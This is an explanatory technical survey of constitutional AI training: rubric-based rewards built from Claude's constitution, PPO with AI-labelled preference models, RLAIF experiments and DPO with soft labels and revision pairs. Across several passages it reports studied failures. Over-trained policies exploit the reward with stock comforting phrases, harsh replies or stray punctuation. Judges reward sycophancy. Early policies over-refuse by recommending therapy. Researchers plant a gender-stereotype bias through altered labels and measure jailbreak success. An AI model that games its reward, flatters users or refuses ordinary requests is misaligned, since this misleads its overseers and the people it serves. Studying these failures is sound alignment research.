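Suppose the judge gives one answer a 20% chance of a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8. Its weighted score is 7.1. If another answer has the chances of a 6 and an 8 reversed, its score is 6.9. The most likely rating is 7 for both, so a pipeline that used only that rating would record a tie.

Wang and colleagues found that such ties are common. On a nine-point scale, the most likely ratings were equal in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. In those pairs, the answer with the higher weighted average was still the better one about 70% of the time. GPT-4o did better overall when it compared two answers directly, but the smaller judges often did better when they rated each answer separately.

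A single rating doesn't show why the judge gave it. A 6 could mean that the answer was vague, rude or slightly dangerous, and the developer can't see how the judge weighed these faults against one another. With a rubric, the judge scores each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores.

For example, a reward might be the weighted sum of two scores, one for how fully an answer meets the request (weight 1) and one for how much it assists harm (weight −1.5). Answer X scores 3 and 2, so its reward is 3 − 3 = 0. Answer Y scores 1 and 0, so its reward is 1 and it ranks higher. If the developer doubles the weight on meeting the request, X gets 3 and Y gets 2, which reverses the order without anyone having to collect new labels or rewrite a principle.

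The remaining problem is how to choose the weights. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) note in *From Constitutions to Control* that developers of earlier rubric rewards, including the constitution-based QA-LIGN, set the weights by hand. Their own method estimates weights from a model's judgements and then lets the developer change those weights.

### Turning Claude's constitution into 329 criteria

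Gaebler and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 divide Anthropic's 2026 constitution into criteria for behaviours that a judge could score. Each criterion has a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale with a description of every level, and notes for the judge. One criterion measures whether a clever argument moves the model towards crossing an absolute limit. The score is 0 if the model holds firm, 1 if it wavers, and 2 if it crosses the limit or comes close.

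The researchers wanted each criterion to cover a single behaviour, with a higher score always meaning more of it. So they replaced a criterion for political balance with two, one for how well an answer develops left-leaning arguments and one for how well it develops right-leaning arguments. A single balance score couldn't distinguish an answer that argues both sides from one that argues neither.

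Some faults can't be detected from a single answer. Praise for a user's poem may be sincere, or it may be sycophantic, telling the user what they want to hear. The judge removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer from the same model and checks whether its assessment of the poem has changed. The team tested for discrimination in the same way, by removing details such as a person's gender.

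The finished rubric has 329 criteria, about 60% of them under avoiding harm and being helpful. Most of the criteria rarely distinguished one answer from another in the planned experiments, so the team used only the 89 whose scores varied enough or that they meant to adjust.

They ran the procedure separately for three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. In each run, the model to be trained did all the judging. It first scored a set of varied answers to each prompt on the 89 criteria. It then read the full constitution and ranked the answers by picking the best, then the best of those left, and so on. The researchers fitted the 89 weights to about 800 such rankings per model, assuming that the chance of picking an answer is proportional to $e^{r}$, where *r* is the answer's weighted score. With only two answers, this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model.

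The fitted weights describe how the model judged, which may differ from what the constitution asks for. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma tended to rank sycophantic answers higher even though its prompt contained the whole constitution, including the parts that discourage sycophancy. An ordinary preference model trained on Gemma's rankings could have learned the same tendency without anyone noticing.

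In a weighted sum, good scores on other criteria can outweigh a score of 2 for crossing an absolute limit, although the constitution doesn't allow that trade-off.

### Changing the weights to change behaviour

To steer a model, Gaebler and colleagues changed only a few weights. They selected the candidate answer with the highest new score for each training prompt, then trained the model on the selected answers with supervised fine-tuning. They repeated this for many settings of the weights, using the same prompts and candidates each time. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Luna, evaluated the trained models' new answers for political lean, helpfulness and harm.

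**Political lean.** The team raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, or did the reverse. All three models' answers shifted in the intended direction, including on seven topics left out of training, such as abortion and gun policy. The shifts covered a range similar to that of existing commercial and open models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of it.

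The prompts here came from a dataset in which the more helpful of two answers was also the less safe one. Raising the weight on four helpfulness criteria made the models more helpful and more harmful, including on kinds of harmful request left out of training. A developer could use the weights to choose a balance between helpfulness and safety, but they didn't remove the trade-off.

In the sycophancy test, each model rated the same piece of writing twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. Penalising sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, and the effect also appeared with written arguments. Some difference remained even at the strongest penalty, and the researchers attributed this partly to scoring errors.

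The adjustments were largely independent. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but rewarding helpfulness moved some models politically to the left, most clearly a version of Gemma trained to be strongly conservative. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following changed little across settings, although some models scored lower than before training.

The rubric also blocked a bias that the researchers planted by altering preference labels for job recommendations so that they increasingly favoured gender stereotypes. Policies trained on the choices of conventional preference models picked up the bias, which spread to film recommendations, while policies trained with the rubric hardly changed. The rubric can record that a model treats men and women differently, but it has no criterion for which of them benefits, so the fitted weights could barely express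 the stereotype.

Steering is easier here than it would be in ordinary training because the team prompted the models to write candidate answers that differed on the behaviours they planned to adjust, such as a brief case for one political side and a strong case for the other. Whenever they changed a weight, there was a suitable answer to select. Notably, the behaviour spread to new topics after fine-tuning on about a thousand prompts for each behaviour.

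Gaebler and colleagues used a fixed set of candidates instead of PPO or GRPO, so the policy had no chance to find new answers that satisfy the rubric without being good. PPO and GRPO allow this because they sample new answers throughout training.

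## Feeding the labels to PPO through a preference model

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every new answer the policy writes. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on the judge's labels and used that model, rather than the judge, to score the answers. PPO then trained the policy to write answers that scored higher.

### From labelled pairs to a trained policy

The reinforcement learning stage of 2022 had four steps.

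1. The model from the supervised stage wrote two answers to each of 182,831 red-team prompts.
2. The judge compared the two answers under a randomly drawn principle, which gave a soft label for each pair.
3. The researchers added 135,296 comparisons in which people had picked the more helpful answer, and trained a preference model on the combined set.
4. PPO trained the policy, starting from the same supervised-stage model, to write answers that the preference model scored highly.

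AI labels were used only in step 2, where they made up 57% of the comparisons, all about harmlessness. People made every judgement about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues expected that a pretrained model with extensive prompting could eventually do without these human labels too, but left this for later work.

The cross-entropy loss for soft labels also handles human choices, which are labels of 1 or 0. The rest of the training is the same as with human labels, and the team kept the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) from its earlier work. PPO gets one number per answer, which doesn't indicate whether a person or a model made the comparisons behind it.

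A preference model can also score answers to prompts that have no comparisons. The researchers ran PPO on the prompts from the labelled pairs and on about 965,000 others that a model had generated.

The same model writes the answer pairs and serves as the starting policy for PPO, so that the preference model learns from answers much like the ones the policy first produces. Its scores should therefore be most reliable early in training.

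### The PPO objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed PPO on simulated robots and video games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). They wanted to take several update steps on each batch of samples, instead of one, without changing the policy so much that its performance collapsed.

For a language model, each token is one action. The policy writes a batch of answers, the preference model scores them, and training takes several steps on that batch before the policy writes the next one. Each step increases

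$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is a token, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the answer so far, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the copy of the policy that generated the batch. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the result was than expected at that point in the answer.

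The probability ratio $\rho_t$ starts at 1 and changes with the policy. If the old copy of the policy gave a token a probability of 20% and the current policy gives it 30%, the ratio is 1.5. Multiplying by the ratio corrects for using samples from a slightly older policy.

Clipping limits how much the objective can gain from a change in the ratio. With ε = 0.2, a value Schulman and colleagues suggest, the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2. Taking the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms limits gains but not losses, as these cases show.

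| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller term | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | No further push up |
| +2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Still pushes up |
| −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | No further push down |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Still pushes down |

Once a good token has become 20% more likely, the clipped objective doesn't reward raising its probability further on this batch. If an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, the full correction still applies. Schulman and colleagues compared methods on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, 0.74 at best with a penalty on KL divergence from the old policy, and −0.39 with neither.

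The advantage needs an estimate of what was expected, which comes from a value model, a second network that predicts the final score from the text so far. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, gives the simplest version:

$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

Suppose an answer to the wifi request scores 1.5. The value model predicted 0.3 from the prompt alone and 1.4 once the answer had advised against hacking. The opening token has an advantage of 1.2, while a token after the advice has only 0.1. Credit goes mostly to the part of the answer that raised the predicted score, even though the preference model scored only the complete answer. Most implementations use a more general formula, of which this is a special case.

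The last part is the KL penalty, which developers usually subtract from the reward to keep the policy close to the reference model. The clipped ratio compares the policy with the copy that generated the current batch. That copy is updated throughout training, so many small changes can add up to a large one. The KL penalty limits the total change because it compares the policy with a fixed starting point.

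Anthropic penalized divergence only weakly. The team's preceding paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), set the penalty's weight β to 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points of score, about the difference between a 50% and a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison. The researchers thought the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. With a penalty this weak, the result depends heavily on the quality of the preference model and on when the developer stops training.

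### What crowdworkers preferred

To test the finished policies, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations in which two models answered each message and the worker chose the better answer. They collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. They then converted the comparisons to Elo scores, where the gap between two models' scores predicts how often workers will prefer one model's answers to the other's.

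The policies trained on AI labels were significantly more harmless than both the supervised-stage model and the policies trained on human feedback, without being much less helpful. Evasive answers almost disappeared. Having the judge reason before choosing seemed to make the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

The assistant trained on human harmlessness labels unexpectedly scored lower on harmlessness late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive, which the evaluators had instructions to mark down. Another measurement fits this explanation. The team trained a model to predict how harmful a crowdworker would rate a conversation, from 0 to 4, and applied it to 256 answers for each of 64 red-team prompts. On this scale, the same assistant became steadily less harmful during training, as did the constitutional policies. The scale is rough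 because workers use it differently.

Some of the improvement could come from the revisions rather than the AI labels. The constitutional policies started PPO from the supervised-stage model, which had already been trained on revised answers, while the human-feedback policies started from a pretrained model.

### Harsh answers and stock comfort

Too much PPO training made the constitutional policies worse. Some answers became overly harsh towards the user. Others included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", which the policy added to its answers to most red-team prompts. One policy, when asked whether white people are superior to other races, firmly rejected the idea, then told the user they were valued and worthy exactly as they were and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more.

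A phrase like this can spread if it adds a little to the score on most prompts. PPO then raises the average reward without the policy having to learn anything about any particular question.

Drawing principles at random and using soft or clamped labels both seemed to help against this. Bai and colleagues also rewrote some principles to steer the judge away from over-reactive or accusatory answers, and the policy's answers seemed to improve. Rewriting a principle changes only the labels, so if it did help, the judge was at least part of the cause of the problem.

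The same problem has occurred with human labels. Many of the early policies in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. To score well on harmlessness, a model only has to recognise harmful requests and decline them, which is easier to learn than being useful. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during PPO partly fixed the problem.

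### When the preference model goes stale

As PPO changes the policy's answers, they look less like the ones the preference model was trained on, and the preference model's scores become less reliable. Researchers call such a preference model stale.

Anthropic's team tested for this in the same paper by splitting its human comparisons into two halves and training a preference model on each. They ran PPO against one model and used the other only as a check. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but later the one that PPO was optimising gave higher scores, so part of the apparent progress was an artefact of that model. Larger preference models were more robust. The test can miss errors that both models share, so it may underestimate the problem.

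The obvious fix is to collect comparisons of the newer policy's answers, retrain the preference model on old and new data together, and run PPO again. The team tested this with two 52-billion-parameter policies, each trained against a different preference model. They trained the first preference model on about 44,000 comparisons of answers by early models. They trained the second on the same number of comparisons, but a third involved answers selected as the best of several, and another third involved answers from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second preference model. Both runs used only helpfulness data.

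With human labels, each such round requires waiting for crowdworkers again. Bai and colleagues noted that AI feedback could automate the whole cycle, but left this for future work.

### A cleaner test of AI labels against human ones

In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google ran the comparison that Anthropic's experiment had left open. They trained the same starting policy with AI labels and with human labels, then had people evaluate the results. The policy was the extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, and the main AI judge was the large version. The judge's instructions asked which summary was better, or which reply was more helpful or more harmful, without using a constitution.

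Lee and colleagues also didn't use PPO. They chose a version of REINFORCE because it is simpler and still effective. REINFORCE is an older method that weights each token's log-probability by its advantage. Their version has a value model and a KL penalty but no clipped ratio. Their results are therefore evidence about AI labels and preference models, but provide little evidence about PPO in particular.

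The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named policy won. The baseline is the policy before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| Small judge's labels against baseline | 68% | 59% | not tested |
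| Direct scoring against baseline | 74% | 65% | 66% |
| Direct scoring against small judge's labels | 60% | 56% | not tested |

AI and human labels worked about equally well on these two tasks. Much of the gain over the baseline on summaries came from length, since reinforcement learning raised the average summary from 132 characters to a little over 160. AI labels did better on harmless dialogue. Evaluators rated each reply separately and judged 88% harmless with AI labels, compared with 76% with human labels and 64% for the baseline. Training on AI and human summary labels together gave no improvement over human labels alone.

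On summaries, the preference model trained on AI labels matched human choices 74.2% of the time, against 79.3% for the one trained on human labels, yet the policies trained with them tied. Lee and colleagues also trained a policy on AI labels from a simpler judging prompt. Its preference model was more accurate, at 77.9%, but evaluators preferred the first AI-label policy's summaries 59% of the time. A developer who chooses a preference model by its accuracy on held-out pairs could therefore end up with a worse policy.

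#### A judge no bigger than the policy

The large judge was much stronger than the policy, so the main result could be distillation. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summary experiment with an extra-small judge. It agreed with people on 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large one, and in 56% of pairs it chose the same position again after the answers were swapped. The resulting policy still beat the baseline 68% of the time, which is not significantly different from the 71% in the main result.

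This may be partly because training a preference model smooths out noise. The preference model trained on the small judge's labels matched people's choices 66.4% of the time, apparently better than the judge, although the two figures come from different test sets. Averaging over both orders also pulls contradictory verdicts towards 50%, where they have little influence.

#### Scoring without a preference model

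Lee and colleagues also tried dropping the preference model, a method they call direct RLAIF. The reward is the judge's probability-weighted rating of each new answer, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. With the same small judge, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those from the preference-model version 60% of the time. The researchers suggest this is because a preference model may imitate the judge imperfectly and may become less accurate as the policy's answers change from the early ones it was trained on. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, and it also changed the judge's task from comparing answers to rating them.

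In the helpful dialogue test, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model. The 66% win rate is direct evidence that a model can improve using its own judgement, without a larger teacher. However, this method requires running the judge on every answer throughout training. With a preference model, the judge labels each pair once, in advance, so a developer can use a much larger judge.

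Over-training also affected these policies, which often ended their summaries with extra full stops or spaces. The researchers removed these before the evaluation. They also chose each final policy from four saved versions by using a model's judgments and reading about a dozen examples, so the win rates are for policies already checked for obvious damage.

### One preference model for each principle

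Drawing a random principle for each label blends the whole constitution into one score. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) introduced MORLAIF, a method that trains a separate preference model for each principle. GPT-3.5-Turbo provided the labels by comparing pairs of answers on about a dozen principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness. During PPO, a formula combined the preference models' scores into a single reward.

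The narrow preference models were generally more accurate at their own tasks than a single model was at predicting overall human preference. Combined, they predicted overall preference better than one model trained in the style of Bai and colleagues. A set of GPT-2-medium preference models did slightly better at this than a single Llama-2-7B preference model, which has about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2-medium.

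In conversations with crowdworkers, a Llama-2-7B policy trained this way beat the single-model version by a large margin. When GPT-2-medium supplied the preference models, the policy did as well as the single-model version. But the advantage shrank as models grew, and Williams expects less benefit for the largest models. GPT-3.5-Turbo was far stronger than any of the policies, so the training was distillation rather than self-improvement.

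Williams tried seven ways to combine the scores, including a weighted sum, the median and the lowest score. Using the lowest score is closer to how an absolute limit should work than a weighted sum is, because high scores elsewhere can't make up for the worst failing. The differences between the methods were too small to distinguish from noise. But the tests measured which answer a judge preferred on ordinary prompts from a dialogue dataset, so a rule meant to prevent rare, serious violations could matter a great deal without affecting the results.

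Separate scores also revealed a flaw in the data. When Williams fitted the weights for the weighted sum to human preferences, only sycophancy got a negative weight, which meant that people had preferred the more sycophantic answers. As with a rubric, a developer can change that weight directly. The other combination rules performed just as well without fitted weights, so the method's success can't be due to the human data used in the fitting.

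### What the pipeline costs

PPO requires running four models: the policy, the reference model, the preference model and the value model. If each has 7 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take 56 gigabytes. The policy and the value model need considerably more memory because PPO updates them, which requires storing gradients and optimiser state. Extra preference models need not add much memory. Williams trained them as LoRAs, small sets of additional weights attached to a shared model, and found that they performed as well as full models and took no more memory than the single-model setup.

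The judge isn't one of the four models because it labels the pairs before PPO begins. This saves computation but makes changing the constitution slow, since the developer then has to relabel the pairs, retrain the preference model and run PPO again.

### PPO in 2025 and 2026

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) says that many recent alignment methods collect pairwise preferences, fit a reward model and then optimise against it. Patel called PPO very popular for language models in 2025, but noted that GRPO does not need a value model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), citing studies from 2024, reports that carefully tuned PPO can beat DPO on harder preference data, especially when the policy needs to find better answers than those in the dataset.

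It is unclear how many leading developers still run PPO on labels from a constitution. AI feedback has spread beyond preference labels, and Lambert describes a more recent move towards rubric-based rewards for tasks without checkable answers. Researchers who work with preference labels often choose a simpler optimiser than PPO. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), for example, reviews PPO as part of the standard formulation but builds its corrections for biased labels on DPO and the closely related IPO.

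## Feeding preference pairs to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective used in PPO, but turned it into a loss that trains the policy directly on the judge's preference pairs.

### From the shared objective to a loss on pairs

The best policy under that objective has an exact formula. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of an online course, derives it by dividing the objective by −β, which turns it into something to minimise:

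$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{g(y)}\right], \qquad g(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here *g*(*y*) is the reference model's probability for an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Over all possible answers these products don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a probability distribution. The expression is then the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, plus a term the policy can't affect. The divergence is smallest when the two match, so the best policy is

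$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{g(y)}{Z(x)}$$

Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 1.36 and 0.5, and dividing by their sum gives the better answer a probability of 73%.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real prompt, because it sums over every answer the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the formula for the reward:

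$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The Z(x) term is the same for both answers, so it cancels. DPO then puts the policy under training in the place of π* and minimises the usual loss for a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$:

$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

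The DPO loss is the preference model's loss from the earlier pipeline, except that an answer's score is β times the log-ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The policy serves as its own preference model, and the constitution affects it only through which answer in each pair is marked as preferred.

### One pair, worked through

If a pair's log-ratios are +2 for the winner and −1 for the loser, the policy gives the winner about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the loser about 0.37 times. With β = 0.1, the margin *m* is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, and the loss is −log σ(0.3) ≈ 0.55.

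The policy and the reference model are identical when training starts, so every pair begins with a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69. In this example the policy has multiplied the odds of the winner over the loser by about 20, yet the loss has fallen by only 0.14. With a small β, the policy can move far from the reference model before the loss flattens out.

Each update pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, with a strength proportional to σ(−*m*). This weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.43 at a margin of 0.3 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3, so pairs that the policy already separates well have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

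The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss as +2 and −1, although in the first case the policy has become less likely to write either answer. The lost probability goes to other answers, which no judge has compared. Lambert shows a training run of a small open model, Olmo 1B, in which the margin widens while the winner's own log-probability falls. This may be harmless in open-ended conversation, where many other answers are also good. It is a bigger worry in mathematics or programming, where the winner may be one of few correct answers.

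DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. At 7 billion parameters each, their weights take 28 gigabytes, compared with 56 for PPO's four models. The pairs and the reference model don't change during training, so a developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once and unload that model. If the constitution changes, the developer still has to relabel the pairs but has no preference model to retrain.

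### What a soft label changes

With a hard label, no finite margin minimizes the DPO loss, so the penalty for drifting from the reference model constrains the policy much less. A soft label *p* for the winner enters the DPO loss as it entered the preference model's loss, with the margin *m* in place of the score gap.

The weight on each update becomes *p* − σ(*m*), which reaches zero when the policy's implied preference equals the label. A label of 0.77 therefore caps the margin at 1.2. With β = 0.1, the log-ratios can then differ by up to 12, which still allows a very large change in the odds. A label of 0.6 caps the difference at about 4.

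This version is called conservative DPO, and it did poorly in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS on labels taken from the probabilities that the much larger PaLM 2-L gave when judging each pair of answers in both orders. On a dataset of plans for everyday tasks, the trained models beat GPT-4's plans 66% of the time with hard labels but only 36% with conservative DPO. On harmlessness data, the win rates were 41% and 40%.

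Conservative DPO was nevertheless the best of the methods at predicting which answer the judge would prefer. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and writing good answers. A policy may accurately reproduce the judge's mild preferences and still have a mediocre most likely answer, which is the one the evaluation used.

The paper's remedy, geometric averaging, multiplies the margin by 2*p* − 1 inside the ordinary loss. A pair labelled 0.5 then has no effect, and a pair labelled 0.95 keeps nearly all of its effect. The table gives the weight on the next update for the worked pair, which has a margin of 0.3.

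| Label for the winner | Hard label | Conservative DPO | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0.43 | −0.02 | 0.05 |

In the last row, conservative DPO lowers the winner's probability because the policy already prefers it slightly more than the judge does. Geometric averaging raised the win rate to 72% on the planning data and 43% on the harmlessness data. The evaluator was the same PaLM 2-L that had labelled the training pairs, so these figures measure how often that judge preferred each method's outputs.

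Geometric averaging also removes the cap on the margin, since its loss keeps falling as the margin grows for any label above 0.5. Bai and colleagues clamped the labels they used after letting the judge reason. If nearly every clamped label is 0.6, every margin is multiplied by 0.2, which is equivalent to ordinary DPO with hard labels and a β one-fifth as large. Clamping was meant to restrain the policy, but here it would weaken the constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference model.

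### Revision pairs and judged pairs

A constitutional pipeline can get preference pairs from either of its two stages. It can label a revision as preferred over its original draft, with no further judging, or it can sample two answers and have a judge pick the one that better fits a principle.

A draft and its revision give a cleaner contrast than two separately written answers. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that separately written answers differ in many ways unrelated to the preference, and the loss doesn't separate those differences from the ones that mattered. A light revision introduces fewer unrelated differences. If the draft and revision open with the same words, those words contribute equally to both log-ratios and cancel exactly, so the training signal starts at the first word that differs.

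To test this, they made four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. GPT-4-turbo wrote the revisions and made the new judgments.

| Source of the pair | Word overlap between winner and loser |
|---|---|
| Draft by the policy, revised by GPT-4-turbo | 43% |
| Two answers by the policy, judged by GPT-4-turbo | 39% |
| Answer by the policy, separate answer by GPT-4-turbo as winner | 24% |
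| Two answers by other models, already judged | 18% |

The revision pairs gave the best results. The strongest model improved by 7.65% on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark whose rankings track human judgements, and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. It was trained with the team's own variant of DPO, described below. GPT-4-turbo also wrote the preferred responses in the third dataset, so a stronger writer can't explain all of the advantage of revising. The experiment provides little evidence about models that revise their own drafts, as the 2022 method requires.

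#### When the revision is not better

When revision makes a good draft worse, the resulting pair trains the policy to prefer the worse answer. In the tests by Stav and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 spoiled slightly more answers to hard reasoning questions than it corrected. If those revisions had been used in DPO pairs, just over half of the pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer would have been labelled backwards. The error rate should be far lower on red-team prompts, where most of a helpful-only model's drafts are bad.

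#### Learning what revisions look like

Even when every revision is better than its draft, every winner is a revision and every loser is a draft, so DPO can learn habits of revision that are unrelated to the principle. Suppose 80% of revisions contain a stock phrase such as "it's important to note" and only 10% of drafts do. If the two are independent, the phrase appears only in the winner in 72% of pairs and only in the loser in 2%. DPO can then lower its loss substantially by making the phrase more likely, whatever the principle was.

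Judged pairs are less likely to teach the policy to use a particular phrase more often. If 30% of the policy's answers contain the phrase, 21% of pairs have it in only the first answer and another 21% have it in only the second. The policy learns to use it more only if the judge favours answers that contain it, as happened with stock phrases of comfort in the 2022 experiment.

In an example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, a revision changes both content and style. The user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. The draft says at one point that two of the restaurants are in Paris, and the revision corrects this to three. The revision also adds a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". The instructions had asked for more engaging and more correct answers, and DPO receives both changes as a single preference.

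In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that such cues can dominate training. They trained six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on pairs from different sources, using the same 10,000 safety prompts each time. In one setting, the model wrote several answers and a separate reward model picked the best and worst. In another, GPT-4o's answer was always marked as preferred over the model's own.

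With GPT-4o's answers as winners, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. At β = 0.1, a loss of 0.01 requires a log-ratio difference of 46, so the policy was easily separating the two sources, as a simple linear classifier could too. Yet these models stayed much easier to jailbreak with adversarial prompts that elicit harmful answers than models trained on their own ranked answers. The latter had the lowest attack success rates in every model family, even though their loss fell slowly and stayed relatively high. The source of the pairs made almost no difference on general benchmarks such as MMLU.

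Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy learned GPT-4o's surface style instead of the reasons for refusing. They didn't test revisions of the model's own drafts. Those would overlap with the drafts far more than GPT-4o's answers did, but the policy could still learn surface style, because one recurring phrase is enough to distinguish a revision from a draft. A developer could run the same check before training. If a simple classifier can tell revisions from drafts without seeing the principle, DPO can probably learn the same shortcut.

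One remedy is to have a judge compare each draft with its revision and, when the draft wins, keep the pair with the draft labelled as preferred. This corrects the backwards labels and makes a revision's style a less reliable sign of the winner. It also requires a judgement for every pair, which removes much of the appeal of revision pairs.

### Pairs the policy would not have written

In the standard recipe, the reference model generates both answers in each pair. DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training, so it can adjust only the probabilities of answers in the dataset and similar ones. If the policy would almost never generate either answer, training on the pair may change little about what it does generate. When developers reuse a public dataset whose answers came from an unknown model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred answers and using the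 result as the reference model. This reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the model that generated the data.

Old preference pairs can make a policy worse once it writes better answers than the pairs contain. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe a hypothetical dataset whose winners score 8 out of 10 and losers 6, and a policy whose answers already score 9. Making the winners more probable would lower the quality of that policy's answers. This is plausible, because models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the winners in UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset. Their DPO variant, anchored preference optimisation, lets the developer decide in advance whether the winner's probability should rise or fall. If the policy's answers are already better than the winners, training lowers the probability of both the winner and the loser, but lowers the loser's more.

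It is less clear how much the source of the answers matters in general. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, swapped the preference data of two models. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons against an older GPT-3 model after training on pairs that included its own answers, and 68.5% after training on pairs made with Llama 7B. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own data and 47.6% with Mistral's. These differences are small compared with the gap between the two models. The swap may also have changed only one answer in each pair, since in the team's usual recipe the other came from a stronger model.

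*AIR* (2025) compared several kinds of preference pair for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Pairs that combined the model's own answers with other models' answers beat pairs made only from its own answers by 2.56 points, and pairs made only from other models' answers by 1.38 points.

This seems to contradict what Wang, Chen and colleagues found, but the two experiments chose winners differently. In *AIR*, annotation scores decided the winner, so an outside answer could presumably lose. In the worst settings of *More is Less*, the outside answer always won, and the label could be predicted from style alone. Results there improved when a reward model chose from a pool of answers by several models, but were still worse than with the policy's own answers. A model may also gain more or less from seeing answers it couldn't have written when the goal is safety rather than general quality.

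### The 2022 recipe with DPO on Llama 3-8B

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the Constitutional AI procedure on Llama 3-8B, with DPO in place of the preference model and PPO. The model first learned instruction-following from a public dataset. It then answered Anthropic's red-team prompts, criticised its answers and revised them, which yielded about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning.

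For the second stage, the fine-tuned model answered each prompt twice, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer under a principle from the 2022 constitution. GPT-4o failed to choose in about 3% of cases, and Zhang dropped those. Zhang then ran DPO on about 5,000 pairs.

| Measure | Before constitutional training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (lower is better) | 71% | 42% |
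| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

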